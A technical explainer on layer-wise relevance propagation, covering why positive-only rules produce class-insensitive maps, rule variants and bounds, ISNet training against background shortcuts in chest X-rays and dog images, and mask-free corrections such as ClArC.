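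No matrix entry is negative, because the z⁺ rule gives opposing inputs zero. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of *rank one*, which has the form $c\,\gamma^{\top}$ for two vectors $c$ and $\gamma$. Multiplying it by any vector $r$ gives $(\gamma^{\top} r)\,c$, a single number times the fixed pattern $c$. The choice of class affects only $r$, so it can change the brightness of the map but not its pattern.

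Consider a network with two neurons, A and B, in every layer. Each A passes 80% of its relevance to the A in the layer below and 20% to the B, while each B passes 40% to the A and 60% to the B. The table shows where one unit of relevance ends up.

| Layers passed | Starting at A | Starting at B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.72, 0.28 | 0.56, 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.69, 0.31 | 0.62, 0.38 |
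| 5 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.66, 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.667, 0.333 |

If A stood for "cat" and B for "dog", their maps would be indistinguishable after ten layers. Each step mixes the two columns in positive proportions, so they can only move closer together. This explains why Kohlbrenner and colleagues obtained nearly identical dog and cat maps with the z⁺ rule. LRP-0 has negative entries, which can prevent the convergence.

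To measure the effect in real networks, the researchers discarded the true relevance at an upper layer and put two random vectors in its place. They propagated both vectors downward and computed the cosine of the angle between the results at each layer:

$$s(u, v) = \frac{u^{\top} v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the two maps have the same pattern, so the starting vector affects only their scale. They used 200 images and five random vectors per image on VGG-16, on ResNet-50 (a deeper classifier with shortcut connections around its blocks), and on a six-layer network trained on small images. Nearly every method they tested, including z⁺, the αβ rule with α = 2 and PatternAttribution, reached at least 0.99. Even in the six-layer network, the median for z⁺ was above 0.999999. The αβ rule converged less on VGG-16 with α = 5 and β = 4, but large values of α and β made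 the maps noisy.

LRP-0 and DeepLIFT did not converge. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets them influence each other from layer to layer. When the researchers removed that interaction, DeepLIFT also converged, which is good evidence that negative values preserve the information.

Composite rules solve only part of the problem. In VGG-16, the LRP-0 layers at the top let the class affect how much relevance each coarse region of the image receives, but under the αβ rule in the convolutional layers, the detail within each region hardly depends on the class. The composite did not prevent convergence in ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. Its last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, where a few overlapping filters are enough to mix the whole image.

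A later experiment shows that a map can highlight the right object without reflecting the network's answer. The z⁺ rule had done well at highlighting the object a question was about in a network that answers questions about pictures of coloured shapes. Sixt and Landgraf trained such a network to 93.47% accuracy and compared 1,000 maps for the correct answer, a wrong answer of the same type, and a different question. Changing the question moved the highlighted area, but changing the answer left the map visually the same. The network combines the question with the image features before its final layers, so the question affects the activations that z⁺ uses. If someone retrained the last layers to answer "sphere" instead of "cube", the map would not reveal the change.

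### How much does this matter in practice?

*When Explanations Lie* also includes a *randomisation test*, which replaces the network's weights with random values, from the last layer down, and checks whether the map changes. Maps from the converging methods stayed similar even after the test had reached the convolutional layers. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) challenged this kind of test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They showed that uninformative maps, whose pixels vary independently, pass it easily, and that channels with large activations tend to keep contributing strongly after the layers above them become random, so a faithful map should change only partly. Methods that do poorly in randomisation tests also often do well in perturbation tests.

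These are fair objections to ranking methods by randomisation, but they don't remove the problem. The cosine test randomises only the starting relevance and leaves every weight and activation unchanged, so preserved activations cannot explain its result. They also don't explain why the same network's maps for two different classes match.

Figures from Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, offer a plausible explanation for why the two kinds of test disagree. They evaluated many methods on VGG-16 with ROAD, a perturbation test that fills in removed pixels from their neighbours, and with a mosaic test. The mosaic contains four photographs, two of them showing the target class, and the score is the share of positive relevance that falls on those two.

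| Method | ROAD, most relevant first (lower is better) | Mosaic (chance is 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺ | 0.199 | 0.506 |
| αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.226 | 0.535 |
| LRP-ε | 0.300 | 0.566 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.244 | 0.621 |
| Contrastive LRP | 0.229 | 0.833 |

The z⁺ rule is among the best at finding pixels whose removal worsens the prediction, but it is no better than chance at telling one class from another. Most benchmark photographs contain a single object, so a rule can score well on a perturbation test by finding the object, and the test rarely exposes this failure.

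The last row suggests that the failure is partly repairable. Contrastive LRP makes one z⁺ map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes, and subtracts the second from the first. *When Explanations Lie* correctly objects that this leaves the convergence in place, but on VGG-16 the small remaining differences are evidently enough to locate the right photographs.

### Two rules that treat the weights differently

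Other researchers have changed how the weights enter the propagation rule itself. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the denominator of LRP-0. A neuron with inputs 3 and 2.9 and weights 1 and −1 has a total of only 0.1. If it holds relevance 0.1, LRP-0 passes on 3 and −2.9, so a neuron that hardly matters can dominate the layer below. Their rule divides by the number of inputs instead:

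$$R_i = \frac{|J_i|}{N} \sum_{j \in J_i} \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{M_j}\, R_j$$

$J_i$ is the set of neurons that input $i$ feeds, $N$ is the number of neurons in that layer, and $M_j$ is the number of inputs to neuron $j$. In a fully connected layer, the leading fraction is 1. The nearly balanced neuron now passes on 0.15 and −0.145. For the original example neuron, with inputs 3 and 1, the rule agrees with LRP-0 because its total and its number of inputs are both 2.

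The rule has no parameters to tune, but it does not conserve relevance exactly. Nyiri and Gibaru describe relevance as conserved up to a multiplicative factor. Adding up the shares shows that, in a fully connected layer without biases, this factor is $z_j / M_j$ for each neuron, so it differs from neuron to neuron. A strongly active neuron passes on more relevance than a weakly active one with the same relevance, and the sum of the scores no longer has a clear meaning. Networks with shortcut connections also need a rescaling step, which brings back division by a sum that may be small.

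Nyiri and Gibaru tested the rule by keeping only the most relevant part of each image and blacking out the rest. On photographs of cats and dogs, with 15% of the input values kept, a classifier based on VGG-16 was right 81% of the time using their rule and 62% using the next best rule. Guessing would give 50%. Their rule also did best on about 2,000 images from 1,000 classes, with VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. These margins are large, but the experiments applied every competing rule alone through the whole network and included no composite, so they do not show that the new rule beats what practitioners normally use.

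Vukadin and colleagues keep only positive contributions, as z⁺ does, but divide them by the absolute size of the neuron's full total:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\left|\sum_k a_k w_{kj}\right| + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

They motivate this *relative absolute magnitude* rule with a network that has two inputs, both equal to 1. One hidden neuron weights the inputs by 2 and −1, and the other weights them by −5 and 6. Each neuron therefore outputs 1, and the network adds these to get 2. The z⁺ rule gives each input half the relevance. The new rule gives them 2 and 6, or 25% and 75% after normalisation, which reflects the much larger positive contribution in the second neuron.

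In the same example, both rules give the first input positive relevance even though it opposes the output. Removing it switches off the first hidden neuron but raises the second to 6, so the output rises from 2 to 6. The new scores also add up to 8 rather than 2. Because the shares are never negative, the rank-one argument applies here too. Vukadin and colleagues get their class-specific maps from a contrastive start, which assigns relevance 1 to the target class and a small negative relevance to each other class.

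They evaluated the rule on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of square patches. Each cell gives the new rule's score on ImageNet, followed by the best score of any other method.

| Model | Their combined score (higher is better) | ROAD, most relevant first (lower is better) | Mosaic (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.272 / 0.207 | 0.184 / 0.177 | 0.885 / 0.886 |
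| ResNet-50 | 0.272 / 0.283 | 0.266 / 0.250 | 0.966 / 0.960 |
| ViT-Base | 0.075 / 0.047 | 0.457 / 0.317 | 0.826 / 0.913 |

The combined score, introduced in the same paper, multiplies a score for local consistency by one for separating classes. On the two convolutional networks, the rule is roughly level with the best alternatives in the ROAD and mosaic tests. On the transformer, it has the best combined score and also leads in an established test of how much the map changes when the input changes slightly, scoring 0.477 against 0.54 for the next best method (lower is better). In the standard removal test, however, it does clearly worse than Grad-CAM, an older method that weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients. Its practical advantage on the transformer is that it scores individual pixels, while most competing methods for transformers give one score per patch.

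### Scores that do not grow with the weights

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, ask how large relevance scores can get. For a ReLU network, the standard bound on the gradient is a product of the sizes, or norms, of the weight matrices:

$$\lVert \nabla f \rVert \le \prod_l \lVert W_l \rVert$$

Large weights therefore allow large gradients. The αβ rule behaves differently because it uses the weights only to compute fractions. Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by ten makes its gradient ten times larger but leaves the fractions as they were. Writing α as 1 + β and starting with one unit of relevance, Binder and colleagues prove that after $t$ layers

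$$\text{sum of positive scores} \le 2^{t-1}(1+\beta)^t, \qquad \text{sum of negative scores} \ge -2^{t-1}\beta(1+\beta)^{t-1}$$

The weights appear in neither bound. For the z⁺ rule (β = 0), the scores are never negative and add up to at most 1.

LRP-0 and LRP-ε have no such protection, since a total near zero can make the fractions very large. LRP-γ has a similar bound if γ is greater than 1 and the opposing contributions to each neuron add up to less than $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times the supporting ones. Nishankar and colleagues use a γ of 0.25, which is too small to meet this condition.

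The bounds matter for averaging. In medical imaging, for example, researchers often run a model on many versions of one image with slightly altered colours, and average the resulting maps. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a number of versions $m$ that keeps the average within $t$ of its long-run value with probability $1 - \delta$, provided that every score lies between $z_l$ and $z_u$:

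$$m = \frac{(z_u - z_l)^2}{2t^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Under the z⁺ rule, the share of relevance that falls in any region lies between 0 and 1. Estimating it to within 0.1 with 95% probability takes 185 versions, however large the network's weights are. With α = 2 and β = 1, the range is $3 \cdot 4^{n-1}$ for $n$ layers, or about 3.2 billion for a 16-layer network, and the formula gives more than 10²¹ versions. The number actually needed is surely far smaller, but the bound is of no practical use in this setting. Every method's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the methods differ only in the constant.

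Binder and colleagues regard independence from the weight norms as robustness, and say that it explains why LRP maps change so little in randomisation tests. Their proof does not fully support the second claim, because it bounds the size of the scores, and two maps can satisfy the same bound but highlight different objects. The rank-one theorem is a better explanation because it concerns the pattern of the scores. A stable average is also not evidence of faithfulness, since a map that did not depend on the model at all would be the most stable.

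### Search, or a different principle

If theory doesn't fix the parameters of the LRP rules, researchers can search for good ones. EVO-LRP, a 2025 method, uses an evolutionary algorithm to adjust them to improve measures such as faithfulness and sparseness. This risks circularity, so a rule tuned to do well in one perturbation test has to be evaluated with a different test and different images to show that it has become more faithful.

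*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, by the two researchers behind Relative LRP, offers a new theoretical foundation instead. It treats relevance as a conserved flow through the network and selects, among all such flows, the one closest in relative entropy to a chosen reference. Using the positive contributions in the forward pass as the reference gives the z⁺ rule, and using the signed contributions gives LRP-0. The αβ rule follows from another reference.

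The framework also produces new rules, including one in which the split between supporting and opposing inputs depends on how active a neuron is relative to the most active neuron in its layer. If the example neuron were the most active, this rule would give its inputs 2 and 0, like z⁺. At half the maximum activity, it would give them 1 and 1, like w². On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network whose hidden values can be negative, this rule had the largest area between perturbation curves of all the rules tested. Measuring the entropy separately for each connection, under the same conservation constraint, produces another rule.

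The principle shows exactly what each rule assumes, but it doesn't determine which reference to choose or how to measure the distance. The paper compares the resulting rules by their faithfulness, localisation and dependence on the class. Theory does narrow the choice in one important way, because a rule with no negative shares, applied through many layers, can't be relied on to explain why a model scored one class higher than another. Choosing among the remaining rules requires experiments.

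## Can relevance maps be used to stop a classifier relying on the background?

The experiments above compared rules for explaining a fixed network, whereas ISNet (Implicit Segmentation Neural Network) uses a fixed rule to change the network itself. In *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) compute relevance maps for every training image and penalise relevance that falls on the background. This penalty changes the weights during training, so the finished model should make less use of the background.

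*Background bias* is a form of *shortcut learning* in which a network relies on a feature of the image background that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. A well-known case is COVID-19 detection from chest X-rays. The most popular open collections of COVID-19 X-rays contained few or no healthy people, so researchers took images for the other classes from other hospitals. A network could then separate the classes by recognising the hospital, for instance from a letter printed near the shoulder. Bassi and colleagues cite a study that identified the source collection accurately even after removing the lungs from every image. Testing on images from the same hospitals can't expose the problem, because those images contain the same shortcut.

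### Turning the map into a training loss

ISNet needs a mask for every training image, with the value 1 on the foreground (the lungs, say, or a dog) and 0 on the background. A person can draw the masks, or a segmentation network can produce them. At each training step, the network classifies a batch of images, which gives an ordinary classification loss $L_C$. LRP then produces a map for each image and class, using z^B at the pixels and LRP-ε with ε = 0.01 in all other layers. Each relevance score is a formula in the network's weights and activations, so standard software can differentiate it and work out how a change in any weight would change the map. Training minimises a combination of the classification loss and a heatmap loss:

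$$L_{IS} = (1-P)\,L_C + P\,L_{LRP}, \qquad L_{LRP} = w_1 L_1 + w_2 L_2$$

$P$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the strength of the penalty. $L_1$ measures background relevance, and $L_2$ keeps the network from lowering $L_1$ in unwanted ways.

To compute $L_1$ for a map $H$ and mask $M$, take the absolute value of every score, because negative relevance also means that the background influences the output. Then divide by the average absolute relevance of the foreground, and set the foreground to zero:

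$$H' = \frac{|H|}{\mathrm{Sum}(|H| \odot M)\,/\,\mathrm{Sum}(M)}, \qquad U = (1 - M) \odot H'$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel, and a tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. A value of 1 in $U$ means that a background pixel has as much relevance as the average foreground pixel.

The next step reduces $U$ to one number. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2022), in the preprint of the same title, give the formula. It sorts the values from the largest, $V_1$, to the smallest and averages them with weights that shrink by a factor $d$ at each position:

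$$r = \frac{\sum_i d^{\,i}\, V_i}{\sum_i d^{\,i}}$$

With $d = 1$ this is the plain average, and as $d$ approaches 0 it becomes the maximum. Lower values of $d$ catch small shortcuts better but make training less stable. Suppose each pixel of a 400-pixel shape in the background of a 224 × 224 image has ten times the relevance of the average foreground pixel, and the rest of the background has none. The plain average is only 0.08, whereas $d = 0.996$, one of the suggested settings, gives about 8.

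Finally, $r$ goes through the function $r/(r+E)$, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1, and the loss is the cross-entropy between that value and zero:

$$-\ln\left(1 - \frac{r}{r+E}\right)$$

All the experiments use $E = 1$, which simplifies this to $\ln(1+r)$. The loss for the 400-pixel shape is then 0.08 under the plain average and 2.2 with $d = 0.996$. $L_1$ is the average of this loss over all images, classes and colour channels.

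Because of the division by the foreground average, shrinking the whole map does not lower $L_1$. Inflating the foreground relevance would lower it, however, and an entirely empty map would have an $L_1$ of zero. $L_2$ removes both ways out by keeping the total absolute foreground relevance $g$ of each map within a range from $C_1$ to $C_2$:

$$L_2 = \begin{cases} (C_1 - g)^2 / C_1^2 & \text{if } g < C_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } C_1 \le g \le C_2 \\ (g - C_2)^2 / C_1^2 & \text{if } g > C_2 \end{cases}$$

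An empty map now receives a penalty of 1. Bassi and colleagues take the range from the maps of an ordinary classifier with the same architecture. Within the range, the foreground adds no penalty, and the classification loss determines which parts of the lungs or the dog matter.

ISNet uses the masks and relevance maps only during training. Once trained, it has the same structure and speed as an ordinary classifier, and it receives the whole image, including the background.

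### Why penalise LRP-ε maps instead of gradients?

The idea of penalising an explanation predates ISNet. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), proposed by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez in 2017, penalises the derivative of the output with respect to each background pixel. If the derivative is zero, small changes to the background do not change the output. RRR worked well in networks with few hidden layers. In deep networks, gradient shattering makes the penalty an erratic target for the optimiser, whether it applies to the derivative or to a Gradient×Input map.

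The follow-up paper by Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, contains a neat account of what LRP-ε changes. In a ReLU network, one can compute an LRP-ε map by running ordinary gradient backpropagation with a single modification. At each active ReLU with activation $a$, multiply the signal $G$ by a factor slightly below 1:

$$G^{\text{in}} = \frac{a}{a + \varepsilon}\, G^{\text{out}}$$

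Multiplying the result by the input gives the map. With ε = 0.01, a neuron with activation 1 passes on 99% of the signal, one with activation 0.01 passes on half, and one with activation 0.001 passes on 9%. LRP-ε therefore suppresses weakly active neurons, and the effect compounds over many layers. This formulation can be written as a short program, LRP-Flex, that works on any network whose hidden layers use only ReLUs.

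Bassi and colleagues also justify LRP-ε through deep Taylor decomposition, because its baseline lies closer to the input than LRP-0's baseline of zero. The difference is negligible for strongly active neurons. With an activation of 2 and ε = 0.01, the baseline moves only 0.5% of the way from zero to the input. A better reason to use LRP-ε is that it mutes weakly active neurons, especially given Sixt and Landgraf's objections to deep Taylor decomposition.

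The choice of rule matters. In preliminary experiments, penalising LRP-γ or αβ maps did not make networks resistant to background bias. Bassi and colleagues suggest that a rule used for this purpose must account for negative evidence and be based on deep Taylor decomposition, but they did not isolate the cause of the failure.

### Why the original needs a map for every class

Suppose a network gives a photograph a logit of 2 for each of three dog breeds, one of which is "pug". Adding a triangle in the corner lowers the other two logits to −1. The pug's probability rises from 33% to 91%, but its logit is still 2, so the triangle has no relevance in the pug map and appears only as negative relevance in the other two maps. A network trained with a penalty on the winning class's map alone could therefore keep using the triangle.

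ISNet therefore penalises one map per class, so its training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of classes. In the Faster ISNet paper, 200 passes through 13,932 images on one graphics card would take 26 hours for two classes, 100 hours for ten, and about 440 days for 1,000. The paper's three new variants need only one or two maps per image, whatever the number of classes.

The *Selective ISNet* explains a quantity that already depends on all the logits. For a class $c$ with logit $z_c$ and probability $P_c$, it is the logarithm of the odds:

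$$\eta_c = \ln \frac{P_c}{1 - P_c} = z_c - \ln \sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k}$$

In the example, the triangle raises $\eta$ for the pug from −0.69 to 2.31, so the triangle's influence now appears in the pug map. In training, the variant explains the class with the lowest logit, because the probability of that class is rarely near 50%, where $\eta$ is zero and the map is faint. This may miss some shortcuts, because a shortcut that shifts probability between two other classes can leave the odds of the lowest class almost unchanged.

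The *Stochastic ISNet* explains one randomly chosen logit per image. The highest logit has a 50% chance of being chosen, and the others share the remaining 50% equally. With many classes, a uniform choice would seldom pick the highest logit, and a shortcut that directly supports the prediction appears in that logit's map.

The *Dual ISNet* propagates relevance from all the logits at once. In a joint LRP-ε map, a shortcut's relevance of 2 for one class and −2 for another would cancel, so the variant also penalises a joint z⁺ map, where nothing can cancel. Once training has removed the background's positive contributions, any remaining negative ones appear in the LRP-ε map. The z⁺ rule is insensitive to the chosen class, but this does less harm here than in an explanation because the joint map covers every class.

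Each pass through the data took 5 minutes with the Selective and Stochastic variants and 13 minutes with the Dual variant, compared with half a minute for an ordinary classifier. Faster ISNet removes the dependence on the number of classes but still makes training at least ten times slower.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

To measure reliance on the background directly, Bassi and colleagues added shapes to it that gave the network a shortcut to the class. In the training photographs of three dog breeds, every pug appeared with a triangle, every Tibetan mastiff with a circle and every Pekingese with a square. They did the same with chest X-rays and photographs of faces. They then tested each network with the shapes as in training, with the shapes removed, and with the shapes swapped to indicate the wrong class.

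The main alternative to ISNet uses one network to segment the image and another to classify it. A U-Net, a standard segmentation network, erases everything but the foreground, and an ordinary classifier labels what is left. GAIN (Guided Attention Inference Network) resembles ISNet but optimises Grad-CAM maps instead of LRP maps. "ISNet with Gradient×Input" differs from ISNet only in using Gradient×Input maps instead of LRP maps.

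Each cell below gives the F1 score with the shapes kept, removed and swapped. F1 combines the share of a class's images that the network identifies with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. The scores are averages over classes, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Dogs | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.926 / 0.419 / 0.071 | 0.775 / 0.434 / 0.195 | 0.974 / 0.641 / 0.398 |
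| ISNet | 0.548 / 0.553 / 0.548 | 0.775 / 0.775 / 0.775 | 0.807 / 0.807 / 0.807 |
| Segment, then classify | 0.519 / 0.519 / 0.518 | 0.618 / 0.619 / 0.618 | 0.794 / 0.794 / 0.794 |
| ISNet with Gradient×Input | 0.550 / 0.545 / 0.545 | 0.542 / 0.544 / 0.417 | 0.496 / 0.499 / 0.503 |
| RRR | 0.851 / 0.548 / 0.299 | 0.464 / 0.458 / 0.426 | 0.794 / 0.770 / 0.557 |
| GAIN | 0.935 / 0.445 / 0.100 | 0.410 / 0.306 / 0.219 | 0.886 / 0.773 / 0.633 |

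The ordinary dog classifier labelled 192 of 201 test images correctly with the shapes in place, 89 without them, and 10 with the shapes swapped. ISNet's scores hardly changed across these three tests. Its F1 of 0.55 on dogs is modest, but the task had only about 300 training images. An ordinary classifier trained without any shapes scored 0.556, so the shortcut had essentially no effect on ISNet's performance.

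Segmenting first was just as stable. ISNet's lead over it was large on X-rays but within the margin of error on dogs and faces. The Gradient×Input version matched ISNet on dogs, where the classifier was the 19-layer VGG-19, but did much worse on the other two tasks, which used the 121-layer DenseNet121. This fits the argument that gradient noise becomes a problem in deep networks.

A vision transformer, a network with built-in attention, and a network trained to outline the foreground and classify the image at the same time also relied on the shapes. The third network's score on faces fell from 0.985 to 0.351 when the shapes were swapped, so being able to outline a face evidently didn't keep it from classifying by the background.

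In the follow-up study, Bassi and colleagues added a white pixel to the top row of images of handwritten digits, and its position indicated the digit. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 65.4% when the pixel was removed and to 12.4% when its position was misleading. The original ISNet's accuracy stayed at 98.5%, and that of the three faster variants stayed between 96.7% and 98.3%.

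A harder test used photographs of 120 dog breeds, with a different number for each breed printed in the corner. The original ISNet would have needed about two months to train on these, compared with about a day for the faster variants. The next table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For two classes, this is the probability that the network ranks a random image of one class above a random image of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

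| Method | Number kept | Removed | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 1.000 | 0.547 | 0.454 |
| RRR | 0.941 | 0.569 | 0.465 |
| GAIN | 0.804 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Segment, then classify | 0.896 | 0.897 | 0.897 |
| Dual ISNet | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Stochastic ISNet | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Selective ISNet | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.799 |

None of the three variants relied on the number, but two of them were less accurate than segmenting first. Applying the same penalty to the relevance maps of several hidden layers closed most of the gap, raising the Selective ISNet to 0.900 and the Stochastic ISNet to 0.885. This change did not help the Dual ISNet, which scored 0.895 with it.

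### X-rays from hospitals the network never saw

Natural shortcuts are more complex than a planted shape, so Bassi and colleagues ran a more realistic test by training networks to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs. All the COVID-19 training images came from one hospital in Brescia, Italy, and all the others from Stanford University Hospital in California. In the test set, the COVID-19 cases came from the Valencia region of Spain, the pneumonia cases from Bethesda, Maryland, and the healthy lungs from Maryland and Shenzhen. They also trained networks to distinguish tuberculosis from healthy lungs, again with training classes from different sources and an external test set.

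| Method | COVID-19 task, F1 | Tuberculosis task, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ISNet | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Selective ISNet | 0.770 | – |
| Stochastic ISNet | 0.731 | – |
| Dual ISNet | 0.715 | – |
| Segment, then classify | 0.645 | 0.667 |
| RRR | 0.550 | 0.728 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.546 | 0.576 |
| GAIN | 0.466 | 0.676 |

The individual errors are more informative than the averages. In the training data, the background distinguishes Brescia from Stanford, and therefore COVID-19 from the other two classes, but it helps little in telling pneumonia from healthy lungs. A network that had learned this hospital shortcut should therefore confuse COVID-19 with the other classes on new data. The ordinary classifier labelled 608 of 1,295 pneumonia images and 143 of 370 healthy images as COVID-19, while ISNet mislabelled 4 and 3 in this way. ISNet did label 157 of the healthy images as pneumonia, but the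 hospital shortcut would not explain that mistake. This pattern is good evidence that the penalty removed the hospital shortcut.

On tuberculosis, ISNet's F1 still fell from 0.974 on test images from the training sources to 0.738 on external images. The ordinary classifier's F1 fell further, from above 0.985 to 0.566. Part of ISNet's drop may come from differences between the patient groups, and part from shortcuts within the lungs, such as the contrast settings of a particular machine. The penalty can't remove these shortcuts, because it only applies to relevance outside the mask.

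Segmenting first has the same limitation, and the classifier can also learn from the shape of the erased region. Bassi and colleagues report that the classifier's decisions drew on lung borders and the erased background. This approach also still needs the U-Net at test time. Without it, the F1 on the COVID-19 task fell from 0.645 to 0.217. ISNet has about a fifth as many parameters as the U-Net and classifier together and ran 70% to 108% faster.

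The X-ray experiments leave some doubts. Each test class again comes from its own sources, so class and hospital remain linked, although the links differ from those in training. The data cover adults from the first months of the pandemic and contain few mild cases, and Bassi and colleagues do not claim diagnostic performance. Bassi and Cavalli co-wrote both ISNet papers, so the second study, which extends the first, is not an independent replication. It describes its variants as comparable to the original, which is true of the Selective ISNet but not of the Dual ISNet, whose score is clearly lower.

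### Does a clean map mean a clean model?

ISNet's training reduces background relevance, so a map showing little of it is expected and is not independent evidence that the trained network ignores the background.

In the same experiments, GAIN did not stop the classifier relying on the background. Its training pushes Grad-CAM maps onto the foreground, yet its F1 on the three dog breeds fell from 0.935 to 0.100 when the shapes were swapped. Bassi and colleagues explain that such a network can learn to produce Grad-CAM maps that hide the background's influence, because Grad-CAM uses only one late layer and earlier layers can move background information into that layer's foreground area. RRR failed differently on the 120 breeds, where the network reduced its penalty by making its gradients smaller everywhere, without focusing on the dogs.

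The Faster ISNet paper describes LRP optimisation as "immune" to GAIN's problem. LRP does follow the signal through every layer, which makes hiding harder, but a small network is enough to show that it isn't impossible. Let the foreground contribute 3 to a logit, and let $b$ be a hidden neuron that has the value 2 when a background shape is present and 0 when it is absent:

$$z = 3 + \max(0, b) - \max(0, b - 1)$$

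The logit is 4 with the shape and 3 without it, so the network uses the shape. Under LRP-0, however, $b$ receives 2 through one ReLU and −2 through the other. The −2 arises because the second ReLU holds relevance −1, and its bias of −1 makes the input's contribution twice the total. The two messages cancel. With LRP-ε and ε = 0.01, about 0.01 is left, compared with 3 on the foreground. If the shape is absent, $b$ is zero and receives nothing. Every training image would have a nearly perfect map, although the shape adds a full point to the logit. (If $b$ were a pixel, the z^B rule would give it a relevance of 1 and expose the trick, but z^B applies only in the first layer.)

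Classifiers can be trained to produce misleading relevance maps. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned standard image classifiers with a penalty that made their maps highlight the wrong regions. The method worked on LRP, Grad-CAM and gradient maps, and the classifiers lost little accuracy. Their objective had the same form as ISNet's, a classification loss plus a penalty on the map. ISNet's users want accurate maps, but training only minimises the loss, which doesn't measure whether a map is accurate.

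Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved a more general result in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. For any classifier, one can construct another that behaves the same on real data but has an arbitrarily different map. For example, suppose two pixels have the same value in every real image. The functions $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1$ then give the same output on all real images. For the input (1, 1), LRP-0 gives the pixels relevances of 1 and 1 for the first function, and 2 and 0 for the second. If $x_2$ is a background pixel, the second map is cleaner, but the functions' outputs differ only on artificial images such as (1, 0), where they are 1 and 2.

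Swapping or removing the background creates this kind of image. Like leave-one-out, this method needs no propagation rule, so it doesn't rely on a relevance map that the network may have been trained to produce. In the small network above, removing the shape lowers the logit from 4 to 3, whatever the map looks like.

ISNet passes this test for the planted shortcuts. When the shapes were removed or swapped, its F1 changed by at most 0.005 across the dogs, X-rays and faces, and the faster variants' AUC on the 120 breeds changed by at most 0.002. The networks evidently did not learn to hide the shapes as in the constructed example. These results, rather than the maps, are the main reason to believe the method works.

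The test can miss changes in individual predictions, because changes in opposite directions can leave the average score the same. It also covers only the shortcut that the experimenters planted. In the follow-up study, they chose $P$ and $d$ using validation images without the planted shortcut, but someone facing an unknown natural shortcut has no such images. Bassi and colleagues address this by planting an artificial shortcut for tuning, which works only if the same settings also suit the natural one. The tests on other hospitals' X-rays are realistic but less direct, because the lungs change along with the background. Placing the lungs from one hospital on the background from another would separate the two effects.

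### Corrections that need no masks

Other methods use LRP to find a shortcut and then edit the network. Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), from *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2022), starts by grouping relevance maps to find images that the network classifies in an unusual way. The user then collects examples with and without the suspected shortcut and finds a direction $v$, of length 1, that separates their activations in a hidden layer. One version of ClArC needs no retraining. It replaces each activation's component along $v$ with the average $\bar{a}$ of the clean images:

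$$a' = a - v v^{\top} (a - \bar{a})$$

*Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) makes this a repeating cycle of finding a shortcut, locating it in the images, correcting the model and testing it again. Unlike ISNet, these methods can deal with a shortcut inside the foreground, but someone has to notice the shortcut first. ISNet only needs the location of the foreground.

The result depends on finding the right direction. The weights of a linear classifier can give the wrong one because they also have to cancel noise, as in the PatternAttribution example. If the signal in that example is the shortcut, the activations are (3, 1) and the classifier's direction is (1, −1). Removing that direction, with $\bar{a}$ at zero, leaves (2, 2), while the same image without the shortcut would give (1, 1), so later layers can still detect the difference. Removing the direction in which the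 signal varies, (1, 0), leaves (0, 1) with or without the shortcut. For this reason, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, estimate the direction from covariances. They found that this estimate matched the true direction more closely and improved the correction of shortcuts in image classifiers, including ones for skin lesions and bone age.

Pruning is an option when nobody has noticed a shortcut. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2024), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, start with images whose explanations a user has approved. They then weaken the parts of the network that those images hardly activate, since an undetected shortcut may depend on them. This also weakens legitimate features that are rare in the approved images.

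## Why do the standard rules fail in transformers, and what does holding attention fixed achieve?

ISNet applies LRP to convolutional networks, whose layers multiply their inputs by weights that stay the same for every image. Transformers also contain layers that calculate their multipliers from the input. The standard propagation rules don't specify how to divide relevance in such a layer. Gradient×Input can still be calculated, but it creates relevance in attention layers and destroys it in normalisation layers. The most common remedy is to treat the calculated multipliers as constants.

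### Attention and layer normalisation

A transformer first splits its input into *tokens*. A token is a word or part of a word in text, and usually a square patch in an image, often of 16 × 16 pixels. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, which later layers update. Many classifiers add one extra token and compute the class scores from its final embedding.

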